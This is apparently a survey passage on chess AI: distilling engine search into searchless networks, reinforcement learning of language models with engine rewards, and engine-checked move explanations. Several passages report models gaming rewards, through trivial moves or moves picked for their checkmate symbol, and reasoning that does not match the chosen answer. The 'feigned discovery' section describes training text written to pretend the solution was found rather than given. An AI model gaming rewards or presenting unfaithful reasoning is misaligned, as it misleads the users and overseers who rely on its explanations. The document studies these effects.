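Full-strength Stockfish, with two seconds per move, was rated 3474 on this scale. The scale comes from a list of computer blitz ratings, and a program that needs 12 minutes per move would not really qualify for that list. Ratings on this scale are also not comparable with those in the ChessBench tournament.

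In internal search, the model writes out the search tree itself, without an outside program. Schultz and colleagues used Stockfish's scores to build minimax trees up to three levels deep, with at most five moves per position. They converted the trees to text and fine-tuned the model on them for 20,000 steps. In one example, the model first gives its highest score to a move to d6. It then examines its top three moves one step further and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

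The model's rating rose as its search trees grew, and 99.6% of the trees had the requested shape. The researchers stopped these games once one side was 12 pawns ahead, because the model sometimes failed to finish won positions. The model has learned how to search, but it has to write out the search as text. Models that reason about chess in words also work through text, but more loosely and without a prescribed tree.

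### A network built for the chessboard

Monroe and colleagues made the student stronger without giving it any search. Their network, Chessformer, treats each of the 64 squares as a unit. Transformers need a way to represent where each unit is, and the usual methods weaken the connection between distant units. That makes little sense in chess, where a bishop on a1 can attack h8. Chessformer instead computes the strength of these connections from the chess position. For each move, it scores every pair of starting and destination squares.

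The network was trained on a fixed set of games that Leela had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. It learned to predict the search's distribution over moves and the result of the game. The table compares the networks on a scale that fixes the largest ChessBench student at 2299.

| Network | Rating | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy only | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
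| Chessformer, value of each legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Largest ChessBench student | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Older Leela network, value of each legal move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |

Chessformer's policy plays better than the ChessBench student with about one fifty-sixth of the computation. The two had different teachers, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to design. But in a controlled test with networks of about four million parameters, the new way of representing position added 83 points over the simplest one. Monroe and colleagues also trained students on games by different types of network, and the students ended up almost equally strong. They concluded that the strength of the search that produces the data matters far more than the network it uses.

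The stronger version is rated 2466, still about 245 points below ChessBench's Stockfish teacher, although the two ratings come from separate tournaments. Search also remains useful to Chessformer. In the full Leela engine, replacing the older network with Chessformer added 105 to 112 points, and Leela versions with Chessformer networks beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

### Unusual positions

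A trained network depends on the positions in its training data, while a search applies the same rules to any position. The Lichess rating of ChessBench's smallest student fell from 2054 to 1539 when it played Chess960, the variant with shuffled starting positions. The multi-action-value model was also trained on Chess960 games, and it beat the largest ChessBench student by 70 rating points in that variant.

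*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the move that ChessBench lists as best. The training data excluded every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish 17's top move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
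| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned how the pieces move well enough to apply the rules to boards it had never seen. Its choice of moves generalized much less well, except on the puzzles, probably because each has only one good move. The low figure for Chess960 starting positions is partly due to the measure, since many opening moves are about equally good and 88.8% of the network's choices were among Stockfish's top ten. With extra pieces on the board, only 43.1% were in the top ten. Even that figure may overstate the decline, because a player with three queens can often win in many ways.

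Complete games are a better test. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Against the usual mix of humans and programs on Lichess, its ratings were similar, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. The paper suggests that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns, so shuffling the starting pieces hurts both sides. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network was rated 1178.

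### Why copying a search is the wrong exercise

Miłosz and colleagues argue that, even in standard chess, training a network to imitate a search prepares it poorly to play without one. One of their reasons is that Leela's policy learns how a search divided its visits among moves, which is only a rough guide to the move that gives a searchless player the best chance of winning. Like a Stockfish score, the visit distribution is based on stronger play than the student's.

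The other part concerns the training positions, which the paper calls the state distribution. Leela's training games come from players that search. A student without search makes more mistakes, which lead to positions that its teachers rarely reached. The student has had little training on these positions, so it is more likely to make another mistake and reach even less familiar ones. This is a well-known problem in imitation learning, called covariate shift. It may affect ChessBench's students less, because their positions come from human games, which contain many mistakes, and their labels cover bad moves as well as good ones.

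The remedy is to let the student learn from its own games. Miłosz and colleagues took a Chessformer network released by the Leela project and had it play against itself without any search. They judged each move by how much it changed the network's own forecast:

advantage = (1 − v after the move) − v before the move

Here v is the expected score, from 0 to 1, for the player whose turn it is. If a player's expected score is 0.50 before a move and the opponent's is 0.40 after it, the player's own expected score has risen to 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The advantage is 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10, so training makes the move more probable. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the expected score.

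Training of this kind can settle on one move too early and never try the others again. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising:

penalty = β × Σ p_original(a) × log(p_original(a) / p_new(a))

If the original network gave a move 30% and the new one gives it 3%, that move contributes 0.30 × log 10 = 0.69 to the sum. At 0.3%, it contributes 1.38. The best value of β was 0.01. Without the penalty, a single sequence of four half-moves from the starting position ended up with 99.9% of the probability, whereas the original network spreads 95% over about 22,000 sequences.

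Some runs also chose moves less randomly when the network evaluated the result as settled, so that training concentrated on positions where the result was still in doubt. Each run took 2,000 training steps, with 1,024 games in progress at once.

| Training after imitation | Puzzles solved | Mates in four solved | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 77.2% | – |
| Self-play with the penalty | 94.7% | 81.1% | +17 ± 8 |
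| The same, with less randomness in settled positions | 94.9% | 81.4% | +12 ± 8 |
| Supervised training on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | – | −258 ± 9 |

The gains in strength are small, and the researchers warn that +17 is the highest gain among the many versions they tried. In a 1,000-game match, the version with that gain scored 52% against the original. Swapping the two networks in the penalty's formula gave a similar rating gain, +16.

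The network in the last row, which trained on puzzle solutions, became by far the best at puzzles but scored only about one point in five against the original network. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the low score to the mismatch of positions. Training on puzzles also changes the kind of move the network learns to choose, since every puzzle has a decisive move and most positions in a game do not. The result shows that training on the wrong positions can make a network play much worse, but it does not measure how much strength Leela loses by training on its ordinary games. The gain from self-play was small, at least in a short run, which suggests that the mismatch explains much less than the absence of search does.

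Self-play mostly corrected near misses. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions, and the solution was its second choice in 71% of these. Self-play fixed 1,595 of them, but none of the 390 where the original network had given the solution a probability below 5%.

Some of the knowledge may already be inside the network without affecting its move. Miłosz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek of a smaller Leela network. In tactical puzzles, its middle layers often identified the winning move, but the final layer then replaced it with a safer one.

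### What gets lost

Long forced sequences suffer the most. The original network in the self-play study finds mates of increasing length as follows, where a solution counts only if every move is correct:

| Length of mate | Solved completely | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

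Part of the decline occurs because a longer solution offers more chances to go wrong. The last column removes that effect by dividing each result by the one for a mate one move shorter. This gives only a rough estimate of how often the network finds the first move, since it treats the position after a correct first move as a typical shorter problem. By this estimate, the first move still becomes much harder to find as the mate gets longer. The network is also weak on difficult puzzles in general, solving only 60.0% of those rated 2400 or higher.

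Strong players who reviewed the largest ChessBench student's games found that when it lost to other programs, it was usually because of a single tactical blunder. In one loss, the student captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop and then lost the bishop to the pawn move g4.

ChessBench's students also cannot account for the history of the game, a limitation that comes from their input rather than from distillation. They receive only the current position, so they cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that treats such a move as a draw, but it does not help the student avoid being forced into a repetition later. Chessformer receives the previous seven positions as well as the current one.

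Slow, positional advantages survive much better, and a network without search can even detect one that Stockfish's search misses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a game in which Leela, playing Black, trapped a white rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4. A Chessformer network without search chooses the same move and gives Black a 40% chance of winning and a 6% chance of losing. If White's pawn on b2 is removed, the rook can escape, and the network's probability for the pawn push falls from 37% to 5%. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its score turned against White only several moves later. The network's developers picked this example, and Chessformer was trained on Leela's games, so it does not show that a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations would do as well.

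The student's score can also be wrong without any warning. In one game, the largest ChessBench student gave up a rook for a knight on b4 and rated its own position as better. Stockfish preferred moving a knight to d4 and rated White as better, and the human reviewers agreed with Stockfish. One move later, the student also rated White as better.

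## Can a language model learn to reason about chess from engine rewards?

Engine rewards make small language models choose better moves. How much the models improve seems to depend on how much chess they know before the rewards begin. In one experiment, the written reasoning got worse while the moves got better. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from chess.

### Engine output written as text

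Before using rewards, researchers tried fine-tuning language models on engine output written as text. The simplest target is the best move alone. In *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained ChessLLM, a model with three billion parameters, on positions paired with Stockfish's best move. It matched Stockfish's move in 40.1% of test positions. In games, it had up to ten attempts at a move each turn, and over 90% of its first attempts were legal.

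The paper gives ChessLLM a rating of 1788, but the match results point to a lower one. It played 100 games against each of three weakened versions of Stockfish:

| Stockfish level | Stockfish's rating | ChessLLM's wins, draws, losses | Rating in the paper | Rating implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1350–1440 | 61, 10, 29 | 1632 | 1470–1560 |
| 1 | 1450–1560 | 56, 7, 37 | 1753 | 1520–1630 |
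| 2 | 1570–1720 | 30, 1, 69 | 1788 | 1430–1580 |

The last column applies the Elo formula to each score. A player who scores 30.5% is about 143 points weaker than the opponent, so the third match cannot support a rating above the opponent's. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the rating after each game, a method whose result depends on the starting value. They also give two accounts of their labels, one in which Stockfish had up to two seconds per search and another in which it had a tenth of a second and looked only one half-move ahead.

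ChessLLM learns nothing about the moves that Stockfish rejected. *ROOK* (Rahn, Jitsev and Sun, 2025) includes some of them in the training text. For each of 40 million positions, the text lists Stockfish's top five moves in random order, then their scores, and finally the best move, so the model has to write down alternatives and compare them before it answers. A small model of 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text, chose Stockfish's move in 22.2% of positions and solved 24.4% of a set of one-move checkmates.

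An even smaller network from the same project, which picks a move directly without writing anything, solved 57% of the checkmates. The two models also differ in how they read the position and in their training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that writing out candidates hurts. It does show that writing them out doesn't make up for scoring them incorrectly. Adding six million training examples of predicting the position after a move raised the candidate-writing model's checkmate result to 32.1%.

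*Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) puts explanations in the prompt instead. Its data set, MATE, has about a million positions, each with two reasonable moves whose Stockfish scores differ clearly. The model has to name the better move. Strategic explanations describe a plan in terms of material, piece activity, pawn structure, space or king safety, following rules that expert players drew up. Tactical explanations give a short continuation from Stockfish and describe the resulting position.

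| Notes in the prompt | Fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | OpenAI's o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 56.4% |
| Strategic | 89.7% | 65.4% |
| Tactical | 94.6% | 77.2% |
| Both | 95.2% | 76.6% |

Guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues conclude that language improves reasoning about chess, but the tactical notes contain engine search results, which the model receives with the question. The high scores show that it can use such notes, and the 63.5% is a better guide to how well it judges moves by itself. The rows also come from separate training sets of different sizes.

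### Binary and graded rewards

A binary reward gives one point for the engine's choice and nothing for any other move, while a graded reward depends on how good the move is.

A sample position from the ROOK data shows the difference. White has a king on h1, a queen on e5, a rook on a1 and pawns on a2, b2, c3, e6, g2 and h3. Black has a king on g8, a queen on g6, bishops on c5 and e4, and pawns on b5, c4, h5 and h7. It is White's turn, and Black threatens to capture on g2 with the queen, which would be mate. White has 29 legal moves, including these three:

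| Move | Stockfish score | Binary reward | Reward by winning chance | Reward by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to b8, check | −1.63 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Rook to g1 | −2.97 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Queen to g5 | Black forces mate | 0 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

The fourth column uses the Lichess formula. The last column is the share of the other legal moves that are worse. Moving the queen to g5 lets Black capture the queen and mate soon afterwards, but Stockfish ranks the move fifth of 29, so it is better than 24 of the 28 alternatives and scores 0.86. A model can therefore have a high average rank even if some of its moves are terrible.

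The reward affects training through comparisons between attempts. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. The program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each answer.
3. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes answers with positive results more probable and answers with negative results less probable.

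Suppose the model makes eight attempts at this position and chooses the rook move four times and queen to g5 four times. Under the binary reward, all eight attempts earn zero, so the model learns nothing. Under the winning-chance reward, the average and standard deviation are both 0.125. The rook moves get (0.25 − 0.125) / 0.125 = +1 and the queen moves get −1, so the model learns to avoid the mate even though it never found the best move.

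But once all eight attempts end in the rook move, they get the same graded reward too, so the model can't learn from comparing them. It will improve further only if it occasionally tries the queen check.

### The plateau at 30%

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on three base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models were Qwen2.5 with three and seven billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with eight billion. The researchers gave each model the position in the standard one-line notation and a list of every legal move, then asked it to reason step by step and give a move.

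The graded reward was the winning chance that the largest ChessBench network predicted for the chosen move. The language models therefore learned from a network that imitated Stockfish but had no search to correct its mistakes. Under both schemes, the models could earn an extra 0.1 for using the right format and another 0.1 for writing in English.

Training used 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles, once each, with eight attempts per position. The test used 10,000 other puzzles, and a solution counted only if every move was correct.

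Graded rewards generally worked better than binary ones. With binary rewards, the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model failed completely, as one would expect if all their attempts at most positions were wrong. Graded rewards also worked better than fine-tuning the same models to name the best move without reasoning. But no model solved more than about 25–30% of the puzzles, compared with 60–80% for human experts, according to the paper.

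Hwang and colleagues also tried rewarding a move by its rank instead of its winning chance. Llama learned better from winning chances throughout training, while Qwen learned faster from ranks at first, but the final results were similar. GRPO may be part of the reason, because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of the difference in scale. In the position above, the rook move's reward lies 71% of the way from the lowest of the three rewards to the highest when the reward is winning chance, and 75% when it is rank.

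The models' reasoning after training was often nonsense. In one test position, White could capture an undefended rook on d4. The larger Qwen model, trained with graded rewards, listed this capture among the "more defensive moves" and chose to take a pawn on d5, where Black could capture the queen. It also described White as having two queens when there was only one on the board.

The researchers then tested whether better examples of reasoning would help. They collected 1,000 analyses by OpenAI's o3, fine-tuned the larger Qwen model and Llama on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning with graded rewards. The models wrote much more thorough analyses but plateaued at a similar level, and Llama was less accurate than it had been without the examples.

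### Did the models know too little chess?

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little chess during their original training. Mathematics is common in that training, which would explain why rewards for correct answers work well in mathematics. In their view, reinforcement learning mainly amplifies abilities a model already has and cannot teach it the chess knowledge it lacks.

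They support this with two tests of the models before chess training. In the first, the models had to give the position after one to five given moves, and every model scored 0%. The second used pairs of moves from MATE. Versions that can follow instructions scored 52–54%, hardly better than guessing. In a separate experiment, models that did not receive a list of legal moves learned nothing useful from the rewards.

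The 0% probably exaggerates the problem. A model had to write the whole new position in the compact notation, so one misplaced piece or wrong count of empty squares made the answer wrong. A model could track most of the pieces correctly and still fail this test.

The notation may also have let the models choose moves without reading the board. They did much worse when the researchers wrote moves as pairs of squares, such as e2e4, instead of in standard notation. Hwang and colleagues suspect that standard notation is more common in the models' original training. But standard notation also marks checks with a plus sign and checkmates with a hash sign. In one sample, the list of legal moves included "Qg7#". The smaller Qwen model said Black's king was in the centre, when it was in the corner, and then chose the mating move. A model could learn to pick moves with a hash sign without understanding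 the position, so some of the 25–30% may not reflect chess ability.

Later work suggests that much more fine-tuning can supply the missing knowledge. Tang and colleagues made reinforcement learning work, even with a binary reward, after fine-tuning on about 40 times as many written solutions as Hwang and colleagues used. *ChessArena* (2025) also fine-tunes before using any rewards, first on conversations about chess and then on selected games. Tang and colleagues' result of 48.1% is not directly comparable with the plateau, because they used a newer model and counted only the first move of each puzzle.

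An experiment outside chess casts doubt on the broader claim that rewards only amplify existing abilities. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a transformer on rules for rewriting strings of letters. A rule might turn "ae" into "c", for example. The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and it received a binary reward for the right letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more text than the model could write.

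Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped at first, but the gains levelled off because those attempts often contained invalid steps, which the model copied. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures, which discourages steps common in failed attempts.

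So rewards can produce methods that a model almost never used before. But this model already knew the individual rules, and the gains depended on how its earlier training had presented them. The chess equivalent of knowing those rules would be reliably working out the position after each move, an ability Hwang and colleagues found missing.

### Single moves or whole lines

If fine-tuning has to come first, its content matters. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compared several kinds of training text on one model, the seven-billion-parameter, instruction-following version of Qwen2.5. The paper first appeared in September 2025 as *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains*.

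Two kinds of examples worked best. "Best Move" examples contain a position and the engine's chosen move, such as f4g2. "Best Line" examples continue for four to six half-moves and end with the change in the evaluation, as in "e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4, −21 centipawns". Neither kind contains an English explanation. In the larger runs, the researchers mixed in smaller amounts of other data, including questions about the board and ordinary instructions, because variety improved the results.

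Reinforcement learning then used four tasks: play a move, pick the best of five moves, pick the worst of five, and list the legal moves of one piece. The model reasoned in words before each answer. The table gives results before and after reinforcement learning. The last column is for a model trained first on Best Move data and then on an equal amount of Best Line data.

| Measure | Best Move | Best Line | Both |
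|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen move is legal | 55% → 98% | 52% → 93% | 54% → 98% |
| Average rank of legal choices (1 is best) | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.83 |
| Correct when picking from five moves | 31% → 59% | 31% → 60% | 31% → 63% |
| Trivial moves | 3% → 12% | 3% → 25% | 2% → 22% |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that are legal | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% | 47% → 90% |
| Reasoning quality, out of 10 | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 5.1 → 4.8 |

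The third row averages the results for picking the best and the worst move. These models received no list of legal moves and wrote moves as pairs of squares. Hwang and colleagues found that either condition severely hampered learning, so the fine-tuning apparently gave these models what Hwang's lacked. The original Qwen model produced a legal move only 8% of the time.

The Best Move and Best Line models are comparable in final strength when they pick from five moves, but the Best Move model does clearly better when it has to find a move by itself, with an average rank of 0.82 against 0.75. Dionisopoulos and colleagues' description of the two models as comparable therefore fits only the first task. The gap was similar in smaller runs, at 0.71 against 0.63. The Best Line model also made twice as many trivial moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook. These moves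 are usually legal and rarely disastrous, so a model can easily collect some reward by making them without understanding the position.

The advantage of Best Line data is that the model's answers mostly still matched its reasoning after reinforcement learning. The Best Move model often gave an answer that had nothing to do with its analysis. In one example, it considered moving its king to f2, wrote about activating its rooks, and then answered b2b3, a move it hadn't mentioned. The Best Line model's reward also rose more steadily during training.

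Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that predicting whole lines teaches a model how positions develop and how to evaluate them, knowledge it can use when reasoning. A model trained on single moves may become good at choosing a move immediately and then produce text that does not affect the choice. This could explain why its moves improved while its reasoning quality fell from 5.0 to 2.2, but the experiment did not examine the models' internals.

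The quality score is the average of ratings by another language model, gpt-oss-120b, for how effective, efficient and faithful the reasoning was. Its faithfulness ratings had correlations of 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers. It checked whether the answer followed from the text, which cannot show that the text produced the answer. It also ignored factual errors. The original Qwen model had the highest quality score of the Qwen versions, 6.3, although only 12% of the moves it mentioned were legal.

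Training on English descriptions of Stockfish's search worked surprisingly badly. The researchers used a program to write these descriptions, which included candidate moves, replies, scores and rejected lines. After reinforcement learning, a model trained on them chose moves with an average rank of only 0.53, little better than random legal moves. Most of the text consisted of stock phrases that a model soon memorises. After a short training run, a small model predicted 71% of the tokens with near certainty, compared with 29% for Best Move data and 24% for Best Line data. Few of the remaining tokens helped it learn about chess. Schultz and colleagues used search trees successfully, but theirs were in a compact notation, and their model had already learned from billions of positions.

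The final models were still weak. The strongest model chose better moves on average than the much larger gpt-oss-120b, whose average rank was 0.66. But when asked to find a checkmate in one move in unusual positions, it succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for gpt-oss-120b. It also did poorly in full games against o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues think this is partly because they trained it mainly on middlegames and endgames, so it played the openings badly.

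Across all the experiments, models that made fewer factual errors and reasoned better before reinforcement learning also performed better afterwards. This agrees with the view that a model needs some existing ability to learn from rewards, though all the models started from the same version of Qwen.

### General models in late 2026

The best general models are now far stronger at chess than the 2024 and 2025 models that the papers above describe as weak. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, is rated 2243 on the Lichess scale. Even older models do well on puzzles. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5 found the first move in 76.7% of puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro in 75.4%, but only in 31% and 44% at the hardest level.

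Exact ratings depend heavily on the test. Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201. In April, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that a preview version of the same model led another leaderboard with only 1874. Rankings also change quickly. Earlier in 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess table in Google's Game Arena, according to Kelly.

These ratings show that a general language model can play good chess, but not how it learned. The improvement could come from more chess in the training text, better general reasoning, direct training on chess or a mixture of these, so the ratings are poor evidence about engine rewards.

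Queen, the model that Bhaskar and colleagues built around Leela's network, is stronger than any of these general models. But its strength depends on that network, which feeds information about the position directly into the language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports that the network alone is rated 2987. Without it, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

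## How are engines used to write and correct explanations?

Researchers give a language model an engine's solution to explain, and they also use engines to discard explanations that contain bad moves. Some small models trained this way choose better moves than the large models that wrote their first training texts. But the engine checks only moves, lines and scores, so false statements about why a move is good get through. All the evidence in this section comes from chess.

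### Forum comments and engine concepts

The first commentary systems learned from comments written by people. In 2018, Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues trained a network on move-by-move comments from the online forum GameKnot. Later systems added an engine, and one from 2022 used it to sort moves into categories such as "excellent" and "blunder". These categories help a program judge a move correctly, but they don't explain why the move is good or bad.

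Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, looked for reasons inside a Leela network. They chose 21 concepts, including king safety, mobility and passed pawns, and located each one as follows:

1. Stockfish 8, an old version with a hand-written scoring formula, scores 200,000 positions for the concept. The researchers keep the top 5% and the bottom 5%.
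2. They run these 20,000 positions through Leela and record the output of a late layer, a long list of numbers h.
3. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the high positions from the low ones. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the concept vector, w.

To explain a move, the program calculates how much each concept changes:

change = w · h(after the move) − w · h(before the move)

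GPT-4o's prompt includes the concepts that change most, the engine's evaluation, and a list of attacked pieces. The classifiers were right on 91% of test positions on average. Five players with Chess.com ratings above 1500 scored comments on 50 moves on scales from 0 to 1 and recorded the types of error in GPT-4o's comments.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness | Illegal moves or missing pieces | Wrong about long-term advantages |
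|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 0.62 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Network trained on the forum | 0.63 | 0.15 | – | – |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.40 | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 20% | 28% |

The forum-trained network was correct fairly often because it wrote very little. For example, its comment on one queen move was "Black moves his queen to a safe square." The concepts made GPT-4o's comments much more accurate about concrete matters but did not improve its judgement of long-term advantages.

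Naming a concept also gives a player little to act on. Cui and colleagues gave o3 different kinds of advice on 100 puzzles and had Stockfish evaluate the positions o3 reached. Its average winning chance was 62% without advice and 61% with the names of the relevant concepts. The researchers also built a tree containing Stockfish's best moves and up to three opposing replies at each turn. The raw tree raised o3's average winning chance to 85%, and a written description of the tree raised it to 81%, so the description kept most of the tree's benefit.

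Thirty students did a similar test with puzzles from a chess book. When the opponent always played Stockfish's top reply, the students averaged 45% without help, 57% with the book's explanations and 60% with o3's. When the opponent could pick the most awkward of three replies, the averages were 44%, 53% and 51%. The results varied a lot, but o3's explanations seem to have covered the main line better than the opponent's other replies.

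### C1: reasoning from a writer that knows the answer

Tang and colleagues trained C1, the small puzzle-solving model described earlier, to find the move as well as explain it. None of the systems above trained a language model to do both. Stockfish searched each training puzzle to depth 24, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the solution in words, using Stockfish's line, the opponent's last move, the puzzle's difficulty rating and its themes, such as "fork" or "pin".

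Tang and colleagues told Gemini to write as if it did not know the solution, an instruction they call "feigned discovery". They wanted C1 to learn how to arrive at a move, and they feared that a writer who openly started from the answer would only justify it. Each text had to be four to ten sentences long, name the squares of the important pieces and explain why the opponent had no adequate reply. They barred Gemini from mentioning engine scores, themes or the fact that it had the solution.

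Fine-tuning used 39,609 puzzles, and reinforcement learning used 39,585 different ones. The researchers selected both sets so that rare themes would appear often enough. The table gives the share of test puzzles in which each model found the right first move.

| Test puzzles | Gemini 3 Flash alone | C1 after fine-tuning | C1 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (100) | 65% | 51% | 65% |
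| Intermediate (100) | 59% | 30% | 39% |
| Advanced (100) | 34% | 30% | 39% |
| Expert (100) | 19% | 26% | 22% |
| Selected by theme (500) | 38.0% | 46.2% | 53.6% |
| All (900) | 40.8% | 40.9% | 48.1% |

C1's overall lead over Gemini comes entirely from the puzzles selected by theme, which resemble C1's training data. On the other 400 puzzles, Gemini is slightly ahead, 44% to 41%.

Reinforcement learning helped at every level except the hardest, where accuracy fell from 26% to 22%. That drop could be chance with only 100 puzzles, but accuracy at the other levels rose by 9 to 14 points. Tang and colleagues suspect that Gemini's reasoning on hard puzzles often fails to capture why the solution works, which leaves reinforcement learning little to build on. Their other experiments fit this explanation. When they chose mostly hard puzzles for reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points,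 compared with 7.2 for the balanced selection. Scarce rewards could also be the cause.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers fine-tuned the model on smaller sets of about 8,000 puzzles:

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 20.1% |
| Without feigned discovery | 16.3% |
| Without the puzzle's themes | 17.3% |
| With several Stockfish lines instead of one | 17.6% |
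| Written by Gemini 3 Pro instead of Flash | 22.8% |

Removing feigned discovery lowered accuracy the most, but the 3.8-point drop on 900 puzzles is only just larger than chance would easily produce. The amount of data mattered far more, with the full method's accuracy rising from 29.7% after 16,000 examples to 40.9% after 39,609.

These tests count correct moves, so they do not show that feigned discovery produces better reasons. Each text ends with Stockfish's move, but the procedure does not check the sentences before it. Those sentences describe a discovery that never took place, since Stockfish's search found the move. A writer who already knows the answer also has little reason to express doubt, which may affect how confident the student sounds.

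### QUEEN: connecting a language model to Leela

C1 has to work out the position from text. QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues published in October 2026, relies on a Leela network with 240 million parameters for much of this analysis. The network has 15 layers, each producing 1,024 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers connected these layers to SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters.

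The connection consists of 16 blocks placed between layers of the language model. Early Leela layers feed early language-model layers, and later ones feed later ones. Each block changes the language model's internal state d using Leela's output e:

new d = d + tanh(g) × attention(d, e)

The attention function lets the model draw on different squares for each word it writes. The gate g starts at zero, and tanh(0) is zero, so the blocks have no effect at first. The gates open gradually during training, which protects the language model from meaningless input early on.

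Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, built a similar system, LLAMIA, at about the same time. They also trained a version that received Leela's assessments only as text, without its internal state. Twelve skilled players compared the two versions' commentary and preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgements. LLAMIA's lead was larger for insight (1.7 points) than for accuracy (1.1 points). This suggests that a short list of moves and scores leaves out information in Leela's internal state that is useful for explanations.

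A new connection is useless until the language model learns to interpret what comes through it. Bhaskar and colleagues taught QUEEN with four sets of questions, in order of difficulty:

| Subject | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Possible moves | Which pieces can check the black king? | 98.97% |
| Pieces after one to eight moves | What is on the fourth rank after the bishop goes to h4? | 99.97% |
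| Possible moves after one to eight moves | Which pieces attack or defend d5 after the pawn goes to e4? | 96.07% |

An ordinary program generated and checked all the answers. Training changed only the connecting blocks and the new vocabulary for squares and pieces, and left Leela and SmolLM3 as they were.

The model had now learned facts about the board but had never explained a move, so the researchers fine-tuned it on the 8,602 analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol that had passed Stockfish's check. The fine-tuned model wrote fluently but still recommended many weak moves and some illegal ones. Its rating was 1782.

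### The correction loop

QUEEN then improved through seven rounds of a loop modelled on AlphaZero's, using written explanations instead of numbers. Here, a mistake is a move that gives an expected winning chance at least ten percentage points lower than Stockfish's best move.

1. **Sampling.** The program collects about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and games between the current model and Stockfish.
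2. **Explaining.** The model explains a position and lists three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them. The detailed procedure uses a stricter limit of five points for this step.
3. **Looking ahead.** The model separately explains the three positions that these moves lead to, called child positions.
4. **Searching for the error.** If one of the child explanations recommends a mistake or an illegal move, or if its evaluation is more than ten points from Stockfish's, the program starts again from that child. It gives up after five attempts.
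5. **Merging.** Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three child explanations into a new explanation of the original position.
6. **Filtering.** The program compares the old and new main lines at the first move where they differ. It discards the new explanation if Stockfish considers its move worse.
7. **Retraining.** The model learns to reproduce the remaining explanations, between 150,000 and 283,000 per round.

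Step 4 finds positions that the model evaluates incorrectly, even though it correctly evaluates the positions one move later. Training on these cases can improve the model because looking one move ahead gives a better evaluation.

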